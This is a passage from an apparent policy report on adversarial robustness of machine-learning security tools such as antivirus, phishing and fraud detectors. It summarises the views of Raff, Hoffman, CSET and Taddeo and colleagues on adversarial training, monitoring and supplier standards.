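Antivirus software on home computers belongs to this last group. Raff and colleagues call robust machine learning "one of the only viable options" in the Cylance case, although they generally rate white-box evasion as impractical because hardly any attacker has full knowledge of a model. In the version published in 2025, they explain that their ratings describe an average company, not every use. Antivirus vendors are an exception because attackers can buy the product. The same applies to a phishing detector that runs in the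 user's browser.

A malware scanner that runs only on the vendor's servers is harder for attackers to study, so the vendor can rely more on query limits and slower checks, and less on the model's own robustness. The vendor loses that advantage if it publishes the same model, as Google did with the one Gmail used to identify file types.

Fraud detection at a bank is also an exception, because the rewards for attackers are high and the attacks are continuous. But a bank can delay a large transfer or ask the customer to confirm it, whereas an antivirus product may have to classify a program before it runs. A fraud model backed by good checks may therefore need less robustness than an antivirus model.

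Raff and colleagues expect the need for robustness to spread, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as companies fix their ordinary security weaknesses. They therefore advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

### Advice to governments

Hoffman warns that hardening a security model can mean choosing between threats. A self-driving car developer who thinks an attack is unlikely might reasonably prefer a system that crashes once in a million miles to a more robust one that crashes ten times as often. But a malware detector always faces attackers, and making it better at recognising disguised malware may make it worse at recognising ordinary malware. The hardened Android detector Sec-SVM, for example, caught fewer unaltered malicious apps than the unhardened version.

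CSET's report makes four recommendations:

- Build security into the design of machine-learning systems and keep testing it as they change.
- Use varied and redundant defences, so that one failure does little harm.
- Identify dependencies that many defenders share, such as public malware collections, and manage the risks.
- Stop rival states from stealing or sabotaging models during development.

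The last recommendation is meant to counter attackers with much larger budgets than ordinary criminals. Hoffman cites a report that a Chinese military unit was buying foreign antivirus products, probably to look for ways to evade them.

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, argue against trying to make AI trustworthy for cybersecurity. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as delegating it while keeping some control. An AI system's past behaviour does not show how it will respond to a new attack, or whether it already contains a hidden backdoor. They conclude that trust is unwarranted and that standards should aim for reliable systems under continuous supervision.

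One proposal would require suppliers to develop models and collect data in house, train the models against attacks, and monitor them constantly. For monitoring, the supplier would keep a copy of the system in a controlled environment and investigate any difference between its behaviour and that of the deployed system. This could reveal tampering with the deployed model. It is less useful against evasion, because both copies have the same weaknesses and would misclassify the same altered file.

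Hoffman agrees with Taddeo and colleagues that testing before deployment is not enough, but they disagree about adversarial training. Taddeo and colleagues want standards to require it, using attacks of sufficient quality. Hoffman warns that artificial attacks can prepare a model for the wrong threats and make it worse against real ones. The malware experiments support Hoffman's caution, since detectors hardened against one set of changes often failed against another. A standard that required adversarial training would also need to require tests with attacks not used in training and limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

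The recommendations also differ in cost. Taddeo and colleagues would require all three measures for national security and defence, but accept that they may be too expensive for average commercial uses. Few companies could carry them out alone. In a 2020 survey that Raff and colleagues cite, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Most of the others would have to buy protection from a vendor, and a weakness in a widely used product would expose many customers.
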